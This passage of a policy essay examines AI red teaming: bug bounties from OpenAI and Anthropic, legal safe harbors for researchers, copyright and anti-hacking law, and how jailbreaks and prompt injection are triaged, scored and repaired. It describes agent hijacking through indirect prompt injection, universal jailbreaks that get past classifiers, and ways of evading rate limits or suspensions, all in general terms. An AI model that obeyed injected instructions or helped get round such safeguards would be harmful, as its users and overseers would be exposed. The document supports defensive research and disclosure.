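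OpenAI gives most of its bonuses for good reports and repeat participation. It multiplies the base reward for high-quality reports, because a reliable demonstration helps its engineers isolate the bug and see when an attacker could use it. A five-level loyalty scheme pays larger bonuses at higher levels, and short campaigns pay extra for testing newly launched features. The company therefore has some influence over where hackers look without having to choose them.

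Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a similar bounty. In May, it moved its vulnerability disclosure programme into the bounty, so all security reports now go to the same place (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic accepts only flaws in its infrastructure and code. It does not pay for attacks that overload its services, physical break-ins, attempts to trick employees or anything involving an insider. A real intruder might try any of these, and a conventional security red team might have permission to try some of them, but few companies would give everyone that permission.

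Anthropic's terms also address the problem that ended curl's bounty. Hackers must supply a working demonstration, and the company may close theoretical or false reports that come from automated scanners or AI. If a report only leads Anthropic to describe a risk in its documentation, the hacker may get $100.

Anthropic's security bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). OpenAI's security bounty had similar exclusions in 2024. For example, the company would not pay someone for getting a model to write malicious code unless this also had a verifiable security impact on one of its services. OpenAI explained that model safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

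In March, OpenAI (2026) introduced a separate Safety Bug Bounty for some of these problems. It covers indirect prompt injection that makes a user's AI agent leak private information or do something harmful, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, including details of how its models reason, and ways to evade account suspensions. The top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek, which is less than a twentieth of the maximum for an ordinary security flaw. A skilled hacker who needs the money therefore has good reason to keep looking for those flaws instead.

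An attack that hijacks an agent must work at least half the time to qualify. This makes triage easier, since staff can reproduce the problem in a few attempts, but it excludes some dangerous attacks. An attacker who puts an instruction on a popular web page could rob many people even if it worked on only one in five visitors' agents.

The Safety Bug Bounty does not cover jailbreaks either, and it specifically rules out those that only produce rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI pays for more serious jailbreaks through private campaigns. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made GPT-5 answer ten biology and chemistry questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000. Hackers had to apply, and testing began the day after applications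 closed.

Anthropic also has a standing programme of this kind, which testers must apply to join. An early version offered up to $15,000 for attacks on safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released, and a later one offered up to $25,000. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets past its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that protect its models. Participants get a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of the latest model with its current filters. Anthropic pays them according to how accurate and detailed the answers they obtain are. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement, which covers even jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed.

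Both companies have made jailbreaks more like ordinary bugs. With a fixed list of questions, staff can check whether an attack works and compare it with others, instead of arguing about how bad a particular answer is. But the lists cover only a small part of what a model might do wrong. Anthropic's advertised reward is for biology, though someone who finds that Claude gives dangerous advice on another subject can still email the company.

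### Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance

Microsoft launched its External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in July 2026. The first of its two parts is a set of unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents. Some of the laboratories study how attackers could manipulate or abuse AI systems, and others study how AI could help defenders. Siva Kumar explains that Microsoft doesn't want to direct the research towards its products, so the laboratories don't have to test anything for the company.

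One of them is Emily Tseng's laboratory at the University of Washington, which studies digital safety and how technology becomes part of people's relationships. Pistorius (2026) reports in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* that the gift was $25,000. If all 18 laboratories received as much, Microsoft spent $450,000, less than three of OpenAI's largest possible bounties. That can support some useful research, but it won't fund 18 teams of testers for long. Tseng had just finished a fellowship at Microsoft Research, so in this case at least, the company was supporting someone it already knew.

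The second part is closer to commissioned testing. Microsoft is building a network of specialists to join its red teaming when its own staff lack expertise, such as in a particular language, culture or type of attack. The network resembles OpenAI's 2023 network. Siva Kumar argues for it by comparing it to computer security, where independent researchers routinely find risks that vendors would have missed. The comparison is good, but many of those researchers worked uninvited, whereas Microsoft will presumably choose the members of its network.

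### Who sets the questions

The main objection to commissioned testing is that the developer decides what to test. OpenAI's staff choose a campaign's first priorities, and both companies' jailbreak bounties come with a list of questions. Developers also supply questions to testers who are more independent. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, used malicious requests provided by OpenAI when it tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. The institute found a universal jailbreak that worked across those requests. Testers can therefore discover serious flaws with someone else's questions, but they are much less likely to discover a danger that nobody at the company thought to ask about.

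CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as keeping a "tighter grip" on their security research programmes, and gives OpenAI's vetting of its network as an example.

Defenders of commissioned testing reply that a company cannot open an unreleased model to everyone, because a model that anyone could test would in practice already be public. Somebody also has to decide who may use a version that will answer any question about biological weapons. OpenAI widened access somewhat by inviting safety researchers, in *Early access for safety testing*, to apply to study its next models before launch, but it still had to choose among the applicants.

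This is a strong argument for letting the developer choose who sees an unreleased model, but a much weaker one for letting it choose what they investigate, because a company can vet testers and require secrecy while still letting them look for whatever they like. OpenAI sometimes does this. Open-ended testing exposed the gaps in DALL-E 3's defences, and outside laboratories applied their own methods to early versions of GPT-5.

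The argument is also much weaker once a model is on sale. Anthropic's jailbreak bounty tests filters that customers already face, but hackers must still apply and keep to its biological questions. Anthropic has a good reason to keep those questions secret, since the answers might help someone make a weapon, but that reason wouldn't apply to most other subjects.

Ahmad and colleagues concede part of the critics' case, writing that red teaming needs thresholds set from outside the company and some way to hold people accountable for the risks it uncovers. Testers hired by the company can provide neither, because they report to it and it decides whether to launch.

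## The case for independent hackers and the legal protection they ask for

Longpre and colleagues want people independent of the developer to test its models once the public can use them. They call every type of testing critical, including testing by staff and invited experts. But they think that only testers the company did not choose can be impartial, and that no company can hire a large and diverse enough group to represent everyone who uses its products.

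To support its point about conflicts of interest, the paper quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which said with a dozen other groups in 2023 that companies must not "assign and mark their own homework". Independent testers have interests too. A startling jailbreak is more publishable than a month of failed attempts, and the paper's 23 authors would benefit from the protection they propose. But these interests differ from the company's and from one tester to the next, so the errors they cause are less likely to be in the same direction.

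The paper also warns that AI companies may follow social media companies, which used their terms of service to keep researchers out. In 2023 more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X, formerly Twitter, because they feared a lawsuit. An AI company has even more control over who studies it. Many social media posts are public, but only the user sees a chatbot's replies, and the user needs an account that the company can close.

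### What seven companies allowed in early 2024

To find out what an uninvited tester could safely do, Longpre and colleagues compared the published policies of seven developers. They checked whether each company offered a bug bounty and a safe harbor, which is a promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers. They also checked whether it explained how it enforced its rules, gave reasons when it acted against a user, and heard appeals. Their table, from March 2024, comes to this:

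| Company | Bug bounty | Safe harbor | Explains enforcement | Gives some reasons | Hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Security and some academic safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | No | Security only | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Security only | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | No | No | No | No | Yes |
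| Cohere | No | Partial: allows stress tests if testers report harmful outputs | No | No | No |

The paper's main text credits companies with slightly more, listing Anthropic among those with a bounty and Google among those with a safe harbor.

All seven companies had a usage policy, and a user who broke it also broke the terms of service. These policies generally prohibited what a red teamer has to do, such as jailbreaking a model or getting it to produce hate speech. They were meant to stop criminals but made no clear exception for researchers. Cohere came closest to making one by allowing intentional attacks on its model, provided that testers immediately reported any harmful output and used it only to document the result.

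The existing safe harbors mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone's account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith, so legal protection for a researcher who embarrassed either company would have depended on that company's opinion of the researcher's motives.

OpenAI had widened its safe harbor to include academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the paper. The authors thought it was still unclear which activities this covered. They emailed OpenAI to ask about research exemptions from its usage policy but got no reply.

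### Suspended accounts

Longpre and colleagues know of good-faith researchers who lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney. They withhold most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, so readers cannot judge how many suspensions there were or whether the companies had good reasons for them.

The case the paper describes involves one of its authors, the artist Reid Southen. Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. The suspensions cost hundreds of dollars because Midjourney gave no refunds. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts. Midjourney changed its terms as well, to threaten people who infringed copyright and cost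 it money by doing so: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

The paper's remaining evidence on researchers' experience comes from informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues. Some researchers waited to see what happened to others before starting similar work. Some chose milder work, such as testing text instead of more disturbing images. Others shared their findings only with close contacts because they did not know what they could safely publish. There was also a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants get into its research programmes.

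The paper calls this an imperfect sample because it leaves out people who were too worried to try safety research or could not get access. It is good evidence that the fear exists but little evidence of how common it is. The paper also notes that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. Many researchers tested ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot, and kept their accounts.

### How the terms have changed

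Much of the 2024 table is now out of date, since both Anthropic and OpenAI pay for a wider range of flaws. Their programmes give hackers a reason to test, but only within limits the companies set. They don't protect someone looking for a kind of flaw they exclude.

In July 2023, many leading AI companies pledged at the White House to "incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". In March 2024, over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking the companies for a safe harbor. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by six of the paper's authors, still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. However, the brief relies on the same review of seven companies, so it is weak evidence about later changes.

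Anthropic's disclosure terms, as quoted by CyberScoop in early 2026, define good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. Testers may do only what is "minimally required" to prove that the vulnerability exists. They must not copy or delete data, or tell anyone else about the flaw without notice from Anthropic, although the company says it fully supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

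These rules suit someone breaking into a server, who can prove a flaw exists by opening one file, but they fit much AI research poorly. One insulting reply proves that a model can be insulting, but a researcher who wants to know whether it treats one group worse than another may need thousands of replies. It is unclear whether Anthropic would accept that many as the minimum. Longpre and colleagues would also set a deadline for secrecy, usually 90 days. A tester who must instead wait for notice before disclosing a flaw depends more on the company's goodwill.

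### Which laws a tester might break

A tester who breaks a company's terms of service breaks a contract. The company can close the tester's account and may be able to sue. Two US laws could add to the tester's legal risk.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, forbids accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. Violators can face lawsuits and criminal charges. Someone with a ChatGPT account clearly has permission to use ChatGPT, but may not have permission to trick it into ignoring its safeguards. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the law is complicated on this point.

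Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Software can be copyrighted too, so researchers worried that the law might apply to evading a model's filters or its limit on how many requests a user may send. A violation can be a crime if it is wilful and for financial gain, which may concern researchers who are paid bounties for finding flaws.

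Companies have used both laws against security researchers, but there is less evidence that AI companies will do the same. Longpre and colleagues cite one court case, The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, in which OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. It is worrying that OpenAI described typing prompts this way, but it did so while defending itself, not while suing a tester.

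In 2022, the Justice Department issued guidance against charging good-faith security researchers under the CFAA. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability". The tester must try to avoid harming anyone and use the results primarily to improve security or safety. Showing that a malicious web page can make an AI agent leak a user's files easily fits this definition, but studying whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to certain ethnic groups may not, because biased advice is not obviously a security flaw. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

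The Justice Department's 2022 policy also does not stop a company from suing, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini warned within a week in *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022). Another firm, Jenner & Block, thought it unclear how much prosecutors would change what they did, in *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*. Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming* reported that the department later began revising its advice on vulnerability disclosure for that purpose. HackerOne also asked the department to explain how the 2022 policy applied to AI, but had received no further guidance by January 2026.

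Some content is illegal to generate even in a test. In some jurisdictions, for example, a person who knowingly asks a model for child sexual abuse images may commit a crime, and no company can give permission for this. Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue clear guidelines and, where appropriate, protect responsible testers, which may require new legislation. Until then, outsiders may have to avoid testing image generators for some of the worst content they can produce.

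### The copyright ruling of 2024

Every three years the US Copyright Office considers exemptions to section 1201. In June 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one that would let researchers study bias in generative AI. A group of academics, HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security research, supported the idea and wanted the exemption to cover research into AI's "trustworthiness" more generally, including discrimination and harmful outputs. The Justice Department and members of Congress also wrote to the Office in favour of protecting AI research.

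The organisations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs objected that such a purpose was "effectively without any limit at all". A group representing creators worried that the exemption could apply to "any computer under the sun".

In October 2024 Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, recommended denying the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress agreed. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Perlmutter first narrowed the request to generative AI that companies run on their own servers, since the evidence was about services such as ChatGPT and Midjourney. Supporters had given no example of section 1201 hindering research on models that people can download. Perlmutter used Longpre and colleagues' own paper against them on this point, quoting their remark that researchers like Meta's models because nobody can suspend a researcher for testing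 a copy on their own computer.

Perlmutter agreed that the research probably did not infringe copyright, but found that section 1201 was not hindering it. The researchers had complained about account suspensions, usage limits and restrictive terms, which companies imposed through their control of their own services. An exemption from copyright law would not have stopped a company from closing an account. The researchers' methods also probably did not violate section 1201.

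Suzy Wilson, a Copyright Office official, said the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201" and stressed that the decision was not a verdict on it, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Perlmutter thought that legislators or another agency might be better placed to act, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which the Office consults on exemptions, had however supported one for AI.

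Harley Geiger, who had argued the Hacking Policy Council's case at the hearing, found some good news in the result. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, Geiger and Tanvi Chopra list three common techniques that the Office does not consider violations of section 1201: using prompts to get past a model's guardrails, opening a new account after a suspension, and evading rate limits. If a company threatens a researcher under section 1201 for using any of these techniques, the researcher can now cite the Copyright Office in reply.

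The ruling is less useful than an exemption. Geiger and Chopra warn that breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security is probably still illegal, and that the CFAA may still apply to other techniques. A company can also still ban someone for opening a new account, even if doing so doesn't violate copyright law.

A new round of the process began in June 2026. The U.S. Copyright Office plans to recommend renewing the exemption for good-faith security research, along with every other existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which opponents have challenged, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The Office has sorted the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' evidence is due on December 7, 2026, and the last round of comments on March 22, 2027. Renewed exemptions will last from October 2027 to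 October 2030.

### A promise not to sue

Longpre and colleagues do not want to wait for new laws, so they ask companies to commit voluntarily to a legal safe harbor against lawsuits and a technical safe harbor against account suspensions. Both would cover research into any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids, not just security flaws.

Under the legal safe harbor, the company promises not to sue, or threaten to sue, anyone who does good-faith research and follows its vulnerability disclosure policy. It gives up any claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that the tester circumvented its protections. It declares the research "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws, so it cannot later claim that the tester lacked permission. It also waives terms of use that would forbid the research, but only for that research. For example, a tester could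 jailbreak a model to study it but could not use the jailbroken model to write spam.

The company promises that if somebody else sues the tester, it will make it known that the tester acted in good faith. This promise would help in court, but it would not pay for a lawyer and could not bind a prosecutor. The paper's summary uses the word "indemnifying", which usually means covering researchers' losses, but none of the proposed clauses commits the company to do so.

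In return, testers must test only the systems the policy covers and report what they find promptly. They must keep the details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for longer if publishing them would be illegal. They may not disrupt the service, destroy data or violate anyone's privacy. A tester who comes across another person's data must stop, report it immediately and delete every copy. Security researchers already work under similar rules. The main change is that biased or dangerous answers would also count as flaws worth looking for.

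For Longpre and colleagues, the most important condition is that the company must not be the sole judge of good faith. A tester the company accused of breaking the rules could defend the research in court. Courts are independent but slow and expensive, so an artist or a student with a strong case might still give in to a threatening letter. The promise not to threaten testers therefore probably matters more to most of them than the right to a hearing.

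### A promise not to close accounts

A tester who is safe from lawsuits can still lose the account they need to continue testing. If Perlmutter was right about where the obstacles come from, the technical safe harbor would help most researchers more than the legal one. It is also harder to provide, because a researcher and a criminal may send a model the same request.

Under this commitment, the company makes "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. It must not limit research on the grounds that the results could hurt its interests. It must offer an access programme in which independent reviewers assess proposals openly and without long delays. It must also let suspended users appeal, and must restore the accounts of researchers it wrongly penalised.

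One proposal is for companies to let universities, government bodies or nonprofits vouch for testers. A trusted organisation would receive keys to the company's API and decide which researchers could use them. The company could trace every request to the organisation holding the key, which would be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role in giving researchers access to Meta's social media data.

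This would spare companies the work of checking thousands of people, and it would give universities a reason to be careful. But a company could defeat the purpose by accepting only a few friendly partners. To prevent this, Longpre and colleagues want the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing resources with researchers, to help choose the partners. They suggest including universities outside the US and nonprofits such as EleutherAI, which develops open AI models.

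A company unwilling to share control over access could use registration and appeals instead. Before starting, researchers would give their names, institutions, API keys and timetable, and list the forbidden subjects they planned to test. If the company's systems later flagged an account, staff would check whether it was registered, and could suspend it if it wasn't. If it was, they would check that the researcher belonged to a recognised institution, that the suspicious requests matched the plan, and that there was no sign the researcher had broken disclosure rules, for example by publishing early.

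Staff who still had doubts could suspend the account and contact the researcher's supervisor. The researcher could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get a decision in about 30 days. The authors expect checking with an institution to exclude the vast majority of malicious users.

It would also exclude many of the people the proposal is meant to protect. Southen, who is listed on the paper without an institution, would have trouble meeting its proposed test. So would selmelc, the hacker identified only by a username who found curl's header flaw. Registration also wouldn't help an ordinary user who happens to find a flaw and investigates it that evening. The proposal would work well for academics, who wrote most of it, but one of the main advantages of independent testers was supposed to be their variety. An appeals process open to unregistered users would fix part of this,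 but it would mean more work for the company.

### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that its customers can adopt. The company had offered a similar promise for ordinary security research since 2022, and it says the new one reflects proposals by Longpre and colleagues, among others. HackerOne has a commercial interest in the idea because it sells access to hackers.

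HackerOne (2026) explains that adopters agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized and not to take legal action over it. They also grant researchers limited exemptions from their terms of service and support them if someone else brings a claim over authorized research. These promises closely match the legal safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed. They cover tests for unintended outputs and attempts to get past a model's safeguards, neither of which the older promise clearly covered.

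HackerOne advises that the company and the researcher should try to agree on whether the research was done in good faith, rather than the company deciding alone. If they can't agree, they should look to established best practices. Protection should cover good-faith research from the start, including work the researcher did before submitting a report, and the company should not withdraw it later because of a disagreement. Resolving disputes this way is cheaper than going to court, but it leaves open what happens when the two sides disagree about what best practice requires.

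Companies have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbor, whereas its older safe harbor is on by default for new programmes. A company that opts in gets a badge on its HackerOne page and can withdraw only through HackerOne's staff. HackerOne named no adopters at the launch. It named Anthropic as a customer, but that means only that Anthropic uses its services. A tester should therefore check for the badge before relying on the protection.

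A company could display the safe harbor badge while listing only one minor chatbot in its programme, because adopting the safe harbor doesn't change the programme's scope. The promise also applies only to AI systems that the adopter owns or controls. Many businesses build products on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and a shop whose chatbot runs on one of these models probably could not authorize an attack on the model itself.

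The largest omission in HackerOne's framework is protection against account suspensions. It has no equivalent of the technical safe harbor, which includes independent review, appeals and reinstatement. A company could keep every promise in the framework and still close a tester's account after receiving an unwelcome report. Exemptions from the terms of service might give the tester grounds to complain, but the framework does not require anyone to hear the complaint.

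### Attackers who pose as researchers

One objection to all these proposals is that criminals will call themselves researchers. A company that suspects someone of using its model to write malware wants to act immediately, without first having to check whether the person is doing research.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on how people behave, an argument they borrow from an earlier proposal to protect research on social media. Anyone could claim to be a researcher, but the claim would not protect them if a later investigation found that they had stolen data, harmed users or hidden a flaw instead of reporting it, and the company could then sue as before.

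The argument for a legal safe harbor is convincing. Lawsuits always come after the event, so a company loses little by waiting to judge someone's conduct. A criminal also gains almost nothing from a promise not to sue that lapses once the crime is discovered. People who use stolen credit cards and false names are unlikely to have been deterred by the terms of service, but an academic with a career to protect may well have been.

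The reply is weaker for account closures, because companies close accounts to prevent harm as well as to punish it. If a model gives someone usable instructions for making a pathogen, it is too late to find out a month later that the person was not a researcher. Longpre and colleagues accept that companies may need to review some exemptions in advance, so they propose registration and vouching. They also admit that their proposals need more engagement with counterarguments and more evidence about the trade-offs.

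The danger varies greatly with the subject. Instructions for making a weapon can do harm as soon as someone reads them, so a company can reasonably check people before protecting their accounts from suspension for asking. An impostor would gain very little from permission to test whether a chatbot gives worse career advice to women. Companies could offer strong protection for that kind of research now, without requiring a university to vouch for anyone, and keep the stricter checks for the few subjects where the answer itself is dangerous.

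## Do the methods of computer security work on AI?

The proposed safe harbors borrow their 90-day deadlines from computer security, and they also assume that testers and developers will follow the cycle that software companies use. In that cycle, the two sides agree on a scope, testers attack and report, the owner triages and repairs, someone retests, and the finding becomes public. curl's header flaw suited this cycle well because the mistake was in one piece of code, anyone could reproduce it, and a simple limit fixed it.

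Sinha and colleagues want AI flaws to go through the same cycle. They regard AI red teaming as a specialised branch of cyber red teaming and think the two kinds of team should merge, as security teams have already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices. Part of their evidence is a review from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, where several of them work. To find out what AI red teams could learn from cyber red teams, it covered 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. All of the AI papers and none of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. However, none of the AI papers reported agreeing on terms beforehand, scanning the system or analysing its vulnerabilities. Published papers don't fully reflect practice, since Google's red teams already combine both skills, but the two groups of researchers don't learn much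 from each other.

Some researchers think AI needs different procedures from those of computer security. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, argue that machine learning poses problems that software disclosure was not designed to handle. Some researchers want separate disclosure centres and bounties, and worry that security methods will impose the wrong structure while the technology is changing quickly.

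### Scope: what counts as a flaw

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a US government pilot in autumn 2024 in which volunteers tried to make a film and television guide reveal spoilers. The pilot also tested a meal planner for harmful advice and a travel adviser for nonsensical plans. Spoilers were a flaw only because the organisers had decided that this product shouldn't give any, whereas a user of a general chatbot might want them.

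In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues divide risks into those people disagree about, such as hate speech, and those nearly everyone considers unacceptable, such as leaking private data. Of the 104 research papers they surveyed, 69 dealt only with disputed risks and 19 only with agreed ones. They think researchers have put too much effort into disputed risks. However, they count bomb-making instructions as a disputed risk because some people may find an answer acceptable in context, and many readers would disagree with that classification.

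AI companies also differ significantly on whether they acknowledge AI-specific vulnerabilities at all, according to *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025). *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, reports that Google recognises four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme. By contrast, the maintainers of curl could mostly decide what to exclude by asking what an attacker gained.

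The Allen Institute for AI tried a different rule when it opened its OLMo language model to 495 hackers in August 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that hackers earned money by showing that the model's documentation needed more information about its purpose, abilities or hazards. The judges only had to decide whether the documentation had prepared users for an output, not whether the output was bad in itself. This makes it much easier to decide what is in scope, but a developer could satisfy the rule by documenting a danger instead of removing it.

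### Attack: the model or the whole system

A conventional red team asks who would attack, what they want and what their easiest route would be. Sinha and colleagues complain that AI researchers often skip these questions. Some studies of jailbreaks, for example, measure how often a model gives a forbidden answer without checking whether a web search would give the same answer. Others assume an attacker with far more skill or computing power than the goal requires.

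Testing a model by itself also can't fully measure its risks. CSET (2025) gives the example of a criminal who uses a language model to plan a break-in. How much the model helps depends on the criminal's existing skill, how they use the model, and the network they attack. Testing the model alone may reveal something about the first two, but nothing about the third. Parts that are safe separately can also be dangerous together, while good controls can make a system secure even when its parts are not.

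The case for security methods is strong here, and AI makes them no harder to apply. A threat model also helps with harms that involve no criminal. For example, Microsoft's testers imagined a user in distress the way a security team imagines a thief.

### Triage: a flaw that appears one time in twenty

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request and then comply with the same request a minute later. This is a serious problem for triage, because curl's maintainers began work on a report by finding out what triggered the flaw.

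Suppose an attack succeeds 5% of the time and the triager tries it 10 times. If the tries are independent, the chance that they all fail is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The triager will therefore probably see no success, and may reject a valid report. The triager would need 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

A flaw that appears this rarely can still matter, because someone who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's rule that an attack hijacking an agent must work at least half the time makes more sense given this arithmetic, because at that rate the chance of 10 failures in a row is less than one in a thousand.

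A single success can also make a problem seem more common than it is. A screenshot of it looks the same whether it took 20 attempts, which suggests a success rate of about 5%, or 2,000, which suggests a much rarer problem. Sinha and colleagues recommend that security teams design tests to account for this uncertainty, for example by randomising them.

The calculation also assumes that the triager is testing the same thing as the reporter. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter reached it and where the reporter was, because local laws may matter. Claude, for instance, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through a website, an API or other companies' products. Most of the 12 reporting systems ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. A report of an AI flaw should therefore contain more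 than a prompt and a reply:

| What to include | Why the recipient needs it |
|---|---|
| Model, version, mode, product, country and date | The same prompt may meet different safeguards elsewhere or later |
| The whole conversation and any settings | Earlier messages can change the answer |
| Number of attempts and number of successes | Staff can work out how many times to try |
| The policy or promise broken, and who could be hurt | Staff may not share the reporter's view of what is wrong |
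| What the answer adds to public information | Severity depends on it |
| Other models on which it worked | Other developers may need a warning |
| Whether the finding is already public | An attacker may already have it |

Coordinating organisations consider the last item critical, but the survey found only two forms that ask for it, those of Google and the CERT Coordination Center, a Carnegie Mellon body that has handled software flaws since 1988. Longer forms put people off, and those in the survey ranged from 7 fields to 53. The number of attempts seems worth including on even the shortest form. Some evidence must stay out of a report, since sending a company an illegal image of a child may itself be a crime.

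After reproducing an output, reviewers still have to decide whether it is a flaw. At the second public red-teaming event at DEF CON, judges worked nonstop all weekend to assess each report by hand, according to CSET. They could do this for a weekend, but a company with a billion users would have to do it every day.

### Severity: a score that can change while the model stays the same

Software companies often rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a flaw's features into a number from 0 to 10. Jailbreaks had no comparable scale in June 2026. That month, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government cut off access to the model, reportedly over a single narrow jailbreak. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said the episode showed that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks. Anthropic began to draft a scale with Amazon,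 Microsoft, Google and others. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes this scale as explicitly modelled on CVSS.

Anthropic's published draft scale rates jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors set the level by adding scores for how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, the level is 0 whatever the other scores would have been.

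Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding Log4Shell at that time, the model would have given an attacker something no other tool could. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak with the same output would score 0. This is sensible, but staff need to date each severity score and may have to lower old scores as public tools improve.

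Under the scale, a company's staff may raise a level above the calculated one, for instance when no repair is likely soon, but they may not lower it. This usefully limits the company's discretion, though staff still choose the scores that go into the calculation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies mostly grade jailbreaks by unpublished rules, and that a finding one company considers extremely serious may barely interest another. They write from experience of reporting jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, evidence of a universal jailbreak that produced chemical weapon instructions, and got only an automated reply.

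The draft covers only hacking. The same approach could work for biology, where an expert can also ask what a novice gains from an answer. It would not work for a chatbot that gives one ethnic group worse medical advice, because there is no attacker and no existing tool to compare the chatbot with.

### Repair: blocking one attack or a whole class

The most serious objection to treating AI flaws like software flaws is that some may have no complete fix. David C makes this argument about prompt injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, a familiar attack on websites, an attacker enters text that the database treats as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and text to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it receives its owner's instructions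 and a stranger's email as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C recommends that developers limit what a model can do after reading untrusted material, and that they consider not using a language model for the job if they can't accept the remaining risk.

Later evidence is consistent with this. Training against GPT-Red's attacks made OpenAI's model much more resistant but not immune. Researchers have also worked for more than a decade on an older kind of attack, altered images that fool image-recognition programs, without solving the problem.

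Sinha and colleagues accept that many AI flaws are unpatchable but deny that this puts AI outside the scope of computer security. Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix either, and the protocol that directs traffic between the internet's large networks is insecure but too widely used to replace. In such cases, security specialists block known attacks, make new ones harder to carry out and add further defences in case the first ones fail. This is a good reply, but it means that the security methods most relevant to AI are the ones specialists use when ordinary repairs have failed.

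Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more optimistic. They say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and reject Google's claim that such repairs require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They add that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. The two views are compatible if Barton-Cooper and Gleave mean particular jailbreaks and their close relatives, while David C means prompt injection in general. Sinha and colleagues suggest recording the general weakness like a type in the Common Weakness Enumeration and each specific instance like a CVE entry.

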